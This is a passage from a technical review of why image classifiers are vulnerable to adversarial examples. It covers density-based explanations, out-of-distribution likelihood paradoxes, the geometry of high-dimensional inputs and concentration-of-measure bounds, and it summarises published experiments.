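Researchers often report the result, which they call the likelihood, in bits per dimension. This is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower score means a higher density. A PixelCNN that gave all 256 levels equal probability would score 8. A score of 3 means that the model gave the actual values a geometric mean probability of 1/8. Small differences in score correspond to enormous differences in density, since one bit per dimension over 3,072 coordinates is a factor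 of 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵.

### Adversarial images and noisy images

The best-known evidence for the low-density explanation is in *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017). They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 92% accurate, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and scored the altered images with a PixelCNN trained only on clean images. The adversarial images typically had likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones, even though the PixelCNN was given no information about the classifier or the attacks. The difference was clearest for attacks that made larger changes, but it was also present for two attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

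Song and colleagues also built a defence, PixelDefend, which moves each colour value by up to 16 steps towards levels that the PixelCNN rates as more probable, then passes the image to the unchanged classifier. It raised accuracy under the strongest of their attacks from 0% to 46%, but those attacks targeted the classifier alone. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack on the classifier and PixelDefend together, which reduced accuracy to 9%. The earlier gain is therefore weaker evidence that low density caused the errors than it first seemed, and moving an image towards higher density does not reliably make the classifier's answer correct.

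A control experiment by Song and colleagues is stronger evidence against the low-density explanation. They added random noise of up to 8 steps to the 10,000 test images. Only 175 of the clean images scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, where higher scores mean lower density, but 9,874 of the noisy ones did. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%, so at least 86% of the noisy images had a lower density than nearly all clean images and were still classified correctly. So although adversarial images have low densities, low density alone does not make a classifier fail.

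Song and colleagues used the same numbers to describe a classifier that does fail on low-density images. It returns the original network's label for images that score below 4.5 and a random label for all others. They calculated that it would be right on about 90.6% of clean images but only 11.0% of noisy ones. The two classifiers differ little on clean images, so the data alone cannot explain why the original network withstands noise. Song and colleagues attribute its robustness to the network's built-in bias, which again constrains the output where data are lacking.

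Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, examined the surroundings of adversarial images more directly. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two for handwritten digits and one (OverFeat, a large network) for photographs. They added random noise to each adversarial image and its original, using 100 noise samples at each strength, and recorded how often the label changed. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial distortion.

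Moving an adversarial image completely out of the region with the wrong label took noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had put it there. Adversarial images are therefore not isolated points, even if random sampling around a clean image rarely finds them. But the original images were much more stable, and kept their labels under noise that changed the labels of many adversarial images. This fits the idea that networks behave more erratically away from the data, but the evidence is indirect, because Tabacof and Valle measured the stability of the labels and not the density of the images.

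### Unfamiliar images with high density

A good density model should presumably assign low density to unfamiliar images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested this by training Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and measuring the density it assigned to images of house numbers from SVHN.

| Images scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
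| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| A uniformly grey image | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The house numbers scored about one bit per coordinate lower than the CIFAR-10 test images. Over 3,072 coordinates, this means that a house number with the average score has a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a CIFAR-10 test image with the average score. A classifier for animals and vehicles has no correct label for a house number, so every answer it gives is wrong. The density model still gives house numbers a higher density than its own training images.

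The same paper reports this pattern for PixelCNN and for variational autoencoders, which generate images from a short code. Averaging five Glow models did not remove it. The pattern does not hold in reverse, since a Glow model trained on the house numbers in SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood. The paper's proposed explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that the two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values but SVHN varies less around them. SVHN images would then get higher likelihoods, as points near the centre of a Gaussian do. Moving the pixel values of either dataset towards mid-grey also raised its likelihood.

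Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, linked these results to image complexity, which they measured as the size of each image after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood across a dozen datasets was below −0.9. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods from diffusion models.

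In a controlled test, Serrà and colleagues averaged images of random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels and enlarged the results to the original size. The estimated density of the images rose with each increase in block size, though they never resembled an animal or vehicle. A high density is therefore no evidence that a classifier will label a coarse image correctly, and it does not support the claim that coarser inputs are safer.

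The effect is so strong that raw likelihood can do worse than chance at spotting some unfamiliar images. When Serrà and colleagues compared random pairs of an SVHN image and a CIFAR-10 training image, Glow gave the SVHN image the lower likelihood in only 8.3% of pairs. After they corrected for complexity by subtracting each image's compressed size, in bits per dimension, from the model's score, the SVHN image was rated less familiar in 95.0% of pairs.

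Nalisnick and colleagues suggest instead that the unfamiliar images lie in a region of high density but tiny total probability. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates pictures that look like house numbers, just as a high-dimensional Gaussian never produces a sample near its centre. They therefore propose flagging groups of images whose average log density is too far above or below that of the training images. This test worked in several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

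### Density depends on the coordinates

Some researchers blame these results on poor density estimates. If they are right, better generative models would fix the problem. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect estimate would not, because density depends on how one chooses to represent an image.

An image's probability density depends on the scale used to measure brightness. Suppose a pixel's stored brightness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 throughout. Image files store roughly the square root of the light intensity, so squaring the stored value roughly recovers the intensity. Squaring crowds dark values together and spreads bright ones apart. On the intensity scale, the density at stored value x is 1/(2x), which is 10 for a dark pixel with x = 0.05 and 0.5 for a white one. Across 3,072 independent values, the all-dark image would have about 10³⁹⁹⁷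 times the density of the all-white image, although their densities are equal on the stored scale. Changing the scale does not change the images, their probabilities of occurring or their correct labels.

In general, an invertible recoding f changes the density to

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a distribution with a positive density everywhere, a suitable recoding can give the points almost any ranking by density. It needs to change only one coordinate. They also prove that a recoding can exchange the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

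A defender of the low-density explanation could reply that pixel values are not an arbitrary choice, because researchers measure the size of an attack in pixel values and most networks receive images in that form. This is a fair reason to study density in pixel space, but it does not explain why a network should fail where that density is low. The experiment with random noise shows that networks often do not fail there.

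Recoding does not change the total probability of a region or the ratio between two densities at a point. However, using the probability requires deciding which images form the region, and using the ratio requires choosing a comparison distribution, such as an estimate of how anomalies are distributed. The corrected score of Serrà and colleagues can be read as such a ratio, with the compressor providing the comparison distribution.

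### How much ordinary photographs differ in density

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, measured the densities of ordinary photographs with a newer kind of model, a network that takes a noisy image and its noise level and returns an estimate of the log density. Training matches two slopes of this estimate to the data. The slope with respect to the image indicates how to remove the noise, as in a diffusion model. The slope with respect to the noise level keeps the estimates consistent across noise levels. At very high noise levels the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian, so its density is known and sets the scale for the estimates at all other levels.

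The researchers trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images, as in the test of denoisers by Kadkhodaie and colleagues. The networks gave nearly the same log densities, although both could be biased in the same way.

Among the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels, the highest density was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest. The densities of 50,000 samples from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian would span fewer than 200 orders of magnitude. The highest-density photographs showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and the lowest-density ones were full of dense texture. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranks ImageNet photographs within each class by a density score with an adjustable exponent. In its examples of hammerhead sharks, the top-ranked images at low exponents also have simple compositions.

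Textured photographs appear in the test set despite their tiny densities because so many different ones are possible. Guth and colleagues infer that the volume of images at each density must grow almost as fast as the density falls. They also found that the neighbourhoods of low-density photographs have nearly as many dimensions as pixel space, even at fairly large scales, whereas those of high-density photographs have far fewer. A single thin manifold with one intrinsic dimension is therefore too simple a model of natural images.

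This spread makes it difficult to use any fixed density as a sign that a model will get an input wrong. The threshold that separated noisy from clean CIFAR-10 images was 4.5 bits per dimension, 1.5 bits above the clean average of 3.0, whereas the ImageNet photographs spanned about 11.4 bits per dimension. The comparison is rough because the datasets and models differ, but it suggests that density varies much more between ordinary photographs than it does when a small amount of noise is added to one of them, so a low density may only mean that a photograph shows gravel or leaves.

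### Errors where the density is not low

The most direct test of the low-density explanation is to look for errors among inputs with a normal density. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirms that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, but it also finds such errors on the manifold, including adversarial examples on approximate manifolds learned by generative models. Networks that withstood these on-manifold examples better also generalised better, and training on such examples improved accuracy on ordinary test images. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore look like ordinary mistakes found by a search, and the inputs need not be unusual.

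For photographs, the manifold has to be estimated. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by using an artificial task whose distribution they knew exactly. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point came from, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The density was uniform over each sphere, so neither had a low-density region.

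They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. To search for errors, they started from a random point and repeatedly moved it in the direction that raised the loss. After each step they put the point back on its sphere, so it never left the data distribution and its correct label never changed. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

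These errors have the same probability density as every correctly classified point on their sphere, but their total probability is so small that none of 20 million random points was an error. They are therefore "low density" in the sense of having small total probability, but not in the sense of having low probability density. The training data are still sparse, since even with 50 million points the nearest training point to a random new one is typically about 1.2 away. But that is true all over the sphere, so sparsity does not distinguish the errors from the correct answers.

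Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on the sphere must be close to most points. If a network has accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million only raises it to about 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point one takes as the pole. The arrangement that keeps errors as far away as possible is a cap around one pole, but a cap containing 1% of the surface already reaches almost to the equator.

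In the experiments, networks with very different architectures came close to this limit. The theorem does not make errors inevitable, because a network can have no errors at all, in which case no input has an error near it. A simpler network, whose design suited the task, had no errors after training on 50 million points. When trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million random test points but still had adversarial examples.

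Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the images and was an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. Geometry alone doesn't force errors to be this close, so their closeness must come partly from what the network learned.

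Low density is therefore a better sign that something has altered an image than that a classifier will get it wrong. Attacks and random noise both lower an image's density, but a classifier that fails on nearly every attacked image can still label most noisy ones correctly. The two cases differ in the direction of the change. An attacker uses the network to choose that direction, and a density estimate made without the network cannot identify it.

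## Why can a small chosen change fool a model that withstands larger random noise?

Random noise moves a photograph off the data manifold at least as much as an attack does. Suppose that images near a given CIFAR-10 photograph vary in 26 independent ways, the upper end of the estimates by Pope and colleagues. On average, only 26/3,072, or 0.8%, of a random change's squared length lies along those 26 directions, and the rest points away from the manifold. Even if the true intrinsic dimension were ten times as high, about 92% would still point away.

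The classifier that Song and colleagues tested still labelled most noisy images correctly, and other networks have withstood noise several times larger than the attacks that fooled them.

### Errors under random and chosen changes

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared small chosen changes with random noise on the same images. They trained a separate small convolutional network to tell apart each pair of classes in CIFAR-10. They moved each correctly classified image in the direction that raised the loss fastest, trying 256 step lengths, and recorded the shortest step that changed the predicted label.

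Each image on which this attack fooled the model then received 2,000 random changes, drawn from a ball whose radius was 2, 5 or 10 times the length of the successful attack. Most of these changes were nearly as long as the radius, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. Random noise counted as fooling the model on an image if even one of the 2,000 changes altered the label the model gave it.

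The researchers repeated the experiment with Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and two existing networks for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The table gives results for test images. For the first three datasets, the results are medians over pairs of classes.

| Images | Fooled by the attack | Of those, fooled by noise 2 times as long | 5 times as long | 10 times as long |
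|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

These figures overstate the danger of noise, since the model had 2,000 chances to misclassify each image. *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?* (Sutton, 2024) gives counts for two images. For a picture of an aeroplane, 4 of 2,000 random changes altered the label when each colour value changed by at most 0.3. For a picture of a cat, 83 of 2,000 did when the limit was 1.6, though a change of 1 is enough to turn black into white.

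The successful attacks were often tiny. For the network that separated cats from dogs, their average length on test images was 0.35. A change of that length, spread evenly over all 3,072 values, would alter each value by less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

Sutton and colleagues tried adding six kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images during training. They found that even large noise did little to reduce vulnerability to attacks, while accuracy fell considerably.

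### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why the direction of a change can matter so much. It multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds the products to get a score, whose sign determines which of two labels the image gets. Suppose there are 3,072 weights, each either +1/√3072 or −1/√3072, so the weights form a vector of length 1.

An attacker who may change each value by 8/255 will raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0006, but all of them push it the same way, so the total shift is

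3,072 × (1/√3072) × 8/255 = √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74.

If a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the shifts cancel. The typical total is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is 55 times smaller than the attack's. Both changes have the same Euclidean length and the same largest change to any value, but the attack points directly at the decision boundary, while only about 1/55 of the random change's length lies in that direction.

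Sutton and colleagues prove a general version for a flat boundary. If the noise comes from a ball whose radius is m times the distance to the boundary, the probability that one random change crosses it in D dimensions is at most

½ × (1 − 1/m²)^(D/2).

For images with 3,072 values, this limit is about 10⁻¹⁹² when m is 2 and about 10⁻⁷ when m is 10. To flip half of all images within 2,000 tries, the noise would have to be about 16 times as long as the attack, or about 114 times as long for images with 150,528 values.

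The networks in the experiment were less stable than a flat boundary would imply. With a flat boundary, 2,000 random changes at ten times the length of the attack would fool fewer than 1 in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but they fooled about 41%. One likely reason is that the attack searched in a single direction, so the nearest boundary may have been closer than the recorded distance. Real boundaries also bend. Noise still has to be much longer than an attack, as the linear picture predicts, and the lower figures for ImageNet fit its prediction that the difference grows with the number of dimensions.

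Sutton and colleagues also show that a gap between the data and the boundary hides the weakness from random tests. They consider two half-balls, one for each class, that touch along their flat faces. In high dimensions, most points lie very close to the flat face, and their distance from it shrinks at the same rate as the part of the noise pointing towards it. Random noise therefore changes the classification of a fixed share of points, however many dimensions there are. If the half-balls are a fixed distance apart, that share falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

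In another of their models, the two classes are balls of radius 1 with centres 0.1 apart. In 3,072 dimensions, if the points are spread evenly, a flat boundary between the centres correctly labels at least 98.9% of them, yet a change of length 0.1 can push at least 98.9% across it. This model does not explain why networks fail on photographs. Shifting the first ball by 0.1 turns it into the second, so the changed points belong to the other class, whereas a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a change too small to see.

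### When the margin grows too

Whether a shift of 1.74 changes the label depends on the margin, which is how far the score is from zero. Suppose two classes differ by a faint pattern spread over the whole image. In one class, each colour value is on average an amount a above or below a middle value, and in the other class the pattern is reversed. If the signs of the weights match the pattern, the average score is a × √3072 for one class and −a × √3072 for the other.

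The margin and the largest shift an attacker can cause therefore both grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. In this case, the attack succeeds on a typical image if the allowed change per value is larger than a, whatever the size of the image.

Having many dimensions helps the classifier find very faint patterns. Suppose the pattern's strength, a, is 0.02, and each value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, far more than the pattern's strength. The average score is then 1.11 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the classifier gets only about 5 images in a million wrong. Randomly adding or subtracting 8/255 from each value has almost no effect on this error rate. An attack of the same size moves the average score to −0.63 and reduces accuracy to about 0.6%. If the pattern is twice as strong (a = 0.04), accuracy under attack is about 97%.

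A linear classifier can thus be almost perfect on ordinary images and stable under noise, yet fail under attack, even when its training data have no gaps. This happens when it relies on a pattern fainter than the change an attacker may make. Neural networks may also rely on such patterns in photographs.

Extra pixels help an attacker when the classifier gives them weight even though they carry no signal. If the pattern occupies only 100 values, the margin stays the same as the image grows, but each additional weighted value outside the pattern lets the attacker shift the classifier's score further.

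Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested whether real networks behave like this linear sum. They limited attacks to randomly chosen parts of the input, such as a random tenth of the colour values, and measured how often the attacks succeeded. Under the linear model, an attacker who controls only a tenth of the values must be allowed to change each one by up to ten times as much to succeed as often as an attacker who controls them all. The Euclidean length of the whole change is then √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large.

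The prediction held closely for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When the size of the change was rescaled in this way, the success curves for different numbers of controlled values almost coincided. The rule is less reliable for attacks limited by the sum of all changes. It also describes only random selections, so an attacker who picks the most useful values can do better. Still, the results are good evidence that, near a photograph, deep networks respond to attacks much as a linear classifier does.

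### Deep networks before and after training

For a small enough change to an image, the rise in a network's loss is roughly the sum of the contributions from all the colour values. Each contribution is the change in that value times the slope of the loss with respect to it. An attack that is allowed to change every value by ε can therefore raise the loss by about ε times the sum of the slopes' magnitudes.

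Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, calculated how this sum depends on image size in an untrained network. Developers usually give units with more inputs smaller random starting weights, so that signals keep about the same strength from layer to layer. A unit with d inputs starts with weights of about 1/√d, so their absolute sizes add up to about √d. Goodfellow and co-authors had treated the typical weight as fixed, which made vulnerability grow in proportion to d.

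The researchers prove that the √d rule holds for almost any arrangement of fully connected and convolutional layers. The proof assumes that the weights are random with an average of zero, that weights in different layers are independent, that about half the units are switched off regardless of their weights, and that every pixel has equivalent connections to the output. The theorem does not cover networks with shortcuts that skip layers, such as the widely used ResNets, although the researchers expect the same principles to apply.

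Training breaks these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the rule on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The slopes still grew with √d, about eightfold from the smallest images to the largest, and vulnerability rose with them. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. The attacks were limited to about 0.08% of the pixel range, far less than 8/255, so the slope approximation should be most accurate here.

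Regularisation, which means adding a penalty or constraint during training, weakened the effect. The researchers used adversarial training, which for small changes is nearly equivalent to a penalty on the slopes. As they increased its strength, vulnerability depended less on image size until the dependence disappeared, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. The networks could reach the same combinations of accuracy and vulnerability at every image size.

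If images are enlarged by copying pixels, a network that began by averaging each block of copies would be exactly as vulnerable as one trained on the original small images. So the extra vulnerability comes from the solution that ordinary training finds, and is not an unavoidable result of the larger image size. In a test with about 80,000 real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, adversarial training achieved a better balance between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size images than on shrunken ones.

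Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that during training, the slopes became gentler at the training images but steeper at the test images, and the difference grew with √d. They suggest that away from its training images, a network tends to return to slopes like those it had before training.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

Some of the starting weights might survive gradient training. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, and each training step changes its weights by adding or subtracting multiples of the training images. If one corner pixel is black in every training image, with a value of 0, the weights on that pixel keep their random starting values. An attacker can then use those weights to change the sum by brightening the pixel.

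In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) assume that all the data lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. Standard training then doesn't change the part of each first-layer weight vector that is perpendicular to this subspace. They prove that the trained two-layer networks have steep slopes in the perpendicular directions, so small changes in those directions alter the answer. Smaller starting weights make the networks more robust. So does a penalty on large weights, because it also shrinks the perpendicular part.

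Their result also explains why noise does less harm. The weights that training leaves unchanged are random, so the effects of random noise mostly cancel, whereas an attacker can read the weights and match their signs so that the effects add up. The result's weakness is that it assumes the data lie in a perfectly flat subspace. Photographs lie near a curved region, and camera noise probably makes them vary at least slightly in every direction. Training would then change all the weights, but only slowly in directions where the photographs vary little.

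Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, allow the manifold to be curved and study how much of the region around it a training set covers. A robust classifier must be right everywhere within some distance of the manifold, a region with as many dimensions as the whole input space. They prove that, for a fixed number of training points, the share of this region within the same distance of a training point shrinks towards zero as the gap between the manifold's dimension and the input space's dimension grows.

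One of their examples has two parallel square planes, one for each class, with sides of length 20 and a distance of 2 between them. Balls of radius 1 around 450 training points cover both planes. If the planes lie in a 502-dimensional space, giving a dimension gap of 500, the same balls fill at most 0.7% of the region within a distance of 1 from the planes.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found in experiments that networks failed in regions the training data did not cover. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles, with 1,000 training points on each. As they added dimensions in which the data did not vary, attacks became steadily more successful. In a second experiment, with data on planes, even adversarially trained networks failed under changes smaller than those used in training, and the changes needed shrank as more of these extra dimensions were added. Training on up to 6,498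 points helped but did not remove the problem.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point, made no errors on the planes under any of the attacks, using the same 450 training points. All training points have a value of zero in the added dimensions, so moving a point in those dimensions increases its squared distance to every training point by the same amount and doesn't change which one is closest. For the planes, the theory guarantees correct labels after any change shorter than 0.75, however many dimensions there are.

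Classifiers trained on the same sparse data can therefore differ in whether they are fragile or robust. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not a general remedy, though. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it on handwritten digits, but the altered digits began to resemble digits of the wrong class.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also report that attacks on the circles were nearly perpendicular to the data. This finding is informative only when there are few dimensions, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to a circle anyway.

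| Dimension gap | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | more than 99.9% |

With a dimension gap of 500, the attacks were slightly less likely than random changes to be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. For photographs, whose dimension gap is in the thousands, we cannot conclude from an attack's angle that it works because it leaves the manifold.

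*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, describes training in two stages. The decision boundary first moves close to the image manifold, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. An image can then cross the boundary after a short move away from the manifold, even though another class may be far away along the manifold. This explanation calls for caution because it assumes that images lie near a smooth manifold and that training produces shallow dimples more easily than a boundary far from the data.

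The dimple explanation predicts that attacks should be roughly perpendicular to the manifold, but random changes are too. A more useful test is whether a network's output changes faster when an image moves away from the manifold than when it moves the same distance along it. The researchers report that attacks restricted to an estimated manifold did need larger changes. Such attacks can still succeed, so dimples cannot explain every adversarial example.

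The data sparsity hypothesis of Paknezhad and colleagues attributes this vulnerability to missing data and spare parameters. It does not assume a manifold or a particular sequence of training stages, so it is compatible with almost any result, including a robust network whose decision boundary happens to be well placed. But it does not predict which directions of change will fool the model or how sharply the output will change along them, so it does not explain why noise and attacks have such different effects. The leftover-weights account explains that difference, at least for simple networks.

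### How large are the regions that a network accepts?

Salvatore and colleagues define a perceptual manifold as the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class, meaning with a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they started with an image of uniform random noise. They repeatedly adjusted its pixel values, keeping each between 0 and 1, to raise the probability of a chosen class until it passed 90%.

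They measured the spread of up to a million such images with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the images along their principal axes, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

This ratio equals 1 if all the variation is along one line, and 3,072 if the variation is equal in all 3,072 directions. It gives their figure of about 3,060 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network. For real images of one class, the ratio was about 10, and the nearest-neighbour method gave about 20.

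Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. The search also had to move further from the starting noise. The squared distance was close to zero for networks with the highest ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. For comparison, the squared distance between two random images is about 512. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

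The figure of 3,060 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the starting noise alone would produce it. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so its ratio should equal D, the number of values in each image, but measuring it from a finite sample of N images lowers it to about D/(1 + D/N). For a million images of pure noise, that gives about 3,063 when each image has 3,072 values and about 130,800 when each has 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues report a ratio of over 130,000 for a standard ImageNet network. The search hardly changed the noise before a standard network accepted it, so the final images kept the spread of the starting images.

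In a control experiment, the researchers also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Images optimised to match a meaningless string of letters had about the same participation ratio as images optimised to match "a photo of a bedroom". The ratio is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned about bedrooms.

The comparison with real images is also uneven, because the values of 10 and 20 describe a collection of photographs, not everything that people would accept. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixel values, so every image with a probability above 90% has a small ball of accepted images around it. Strictly speaking, the accepted region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, including the robust ones. The set of images that people would call a cat also has all 3,072 dimensions, since a cat photograph with faint noise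 still shows a cat.

The correlation with robust accuracy is real but may have a simpler explanation. In a robust network, the output changes slowly as the pixels change, so the search has to change the starting noise a lot, and the final images depend more on the network and less on that noise. The slow change in output could therefore produce both a low participation ratio and a high robust accuracy. Searches that start from photographs would help to settle this. The researchers ran such searches and found distances slightly shorter than those from noise, but they did not report the participation ratio. For a standard network, that ratio would probably stay near 10, because the changes would be too small to affect the spread of the photographs.

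Two other results count against the ratio being the cause of vulnerability. One network had a robust accuracy of 43% although its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class, so a network can be considerably robust with a ratio close to the maximum. The researchers' own geometric model, in which each accepted region is an ellipsoid, gives a squared distance of about 50, or a distance of about 7, from a random image to a region with all 3,072 dimensions. That is about four times the 1.74 that an image moves when every value changes by 8/255.

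The searches show that a small change to almost any noise image can make a standard network confident that the image belongs to any chosen class. The most robust networks required large changes, and for a few classes these turned the noise into recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These pictures are evidence that robust networks respond to features people can see, and stronger evidence than the participation ratio.

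### Constant predictions on unfamiliar images

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* that as images became less like the training data, for example through stronger blur or noise, networks' outputs often tended towards one constant value. This value was close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the image. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that means a probability of about 10% for each. If the outputs were unconstrained away from the training data, they should have become erratic instead.

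Their explanation is that unfamiliar images produce weaker signals inside the network, so the output is dominated by constants that each layer adds whatever the image. The researchers found this pattern on eight datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers, and proved a version of it for a simplified type of network. The pattern is only a tendency, and some unfamiliar images still get confident answers.

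This result is compatible with the searches by Salvatore and colleagues, because nobody chose the unfamiliar images to raise the network's confidence. A network can give a hesitant answer to a noisy image and a confident one to another image a short distance away, just as a linear classifier's output changes little under coin-flip changes but a lot under aligned ones. Kang and colleagues use the network's tendency to give hesitant answers to unfamiliar images to decide when a system should abstain. This can catch many badly blurred photographs, but an attacker can keep adjusting an image until the network is confident of the wrong label.

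## Do more pixels make a model easier to fool?

Networks trained in the ordinary way usually become easier to fool as images get larger, at least if one measures the size of a change per pixel. Experiments suggest that the cause is more likely to be what the networks learn than the number of pixels itself. Some theorems seem to show that every classifier must become easier to fool once the input has enough dimensions, but their assumptions do not hold for photographs.

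Adding 8/255 to every colour value looks about equally faint on a large image and a small one, but the Euclidean length of this change is 1.74 at 32 by 32 pixels and 12.2 at 224 by 224. To compare images of different sizes fairly, researchers often use the mean squared change, which is the squared Euclidean length divided by the number of colour values. It is about 0.001 at both sizes, and its square root gives the typical change to a single value.

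### Concentration of measure

In a space with many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to any set that contains half of them, a property called concentration of measure. For example, if an image's 3,072 colour values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each value has a standard deviation of 0.29, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.005. If such images are divided into a darker and a brighter half by average brightness, nearly every image's average is within 0.016 of the dividing line, so raising each value by about 4/255 moves almost any dark image into the bright half.

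The Euclidean distance to this dividing line is rarely more than 0.9, however many dimensions there are. But the typical distance between two random images grows from 22.6 in 3,072 dimensions to 158 in 150,528, so the dividing line gets closer relative to the distances between images.

If a set of any shape fills at least half of the unit cube, at most e^(−πε²) of the cube's volume lies farther than ε from it. This limit is 4.3% for ε = 1 and less than 1 in 10,000 for ε = 1.74. Gilmer and colleagues' result for concentric spheres depends on the same effect.

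Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, applied this to classifiers. Suppose a classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to the label "cat". Everything else then fills at least half, so nearly every point in the cube is a short distance from a different label. The cat images that are safe from changes of length ε must lie in the small remainder, whose volume is at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Let U be the highest density that the cat images reach anywhere, on a scale where an even spread over the cube has density 1. The probability that a cat image is safe is then at most U times that volume. So a random cat image either gets a wrong label already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

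1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The original paper prints the exponent as −2πε², a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.

For images of pure random noise, U is 1, so in 3,072 dimensions a change of the same length as shifting every value by 8/255 is enough to fool any such classifier on more than 99.999% of them. For a fixed mean squared change, ε² grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the guarantee gets stronger as images get larger.

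The theorem guarantees that a short change exists, but that change may be noticeable. If a classifier only checks whether one colour value is above 0.5, an attacker needs to change only that value, but may have to change it a lot. Shafahi and colleagues accordingly found that the guarantee for the unit cube is much weaker when the limit is on the max norm, which is the largest change to any single value.

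### Why the bound is empty for photographs

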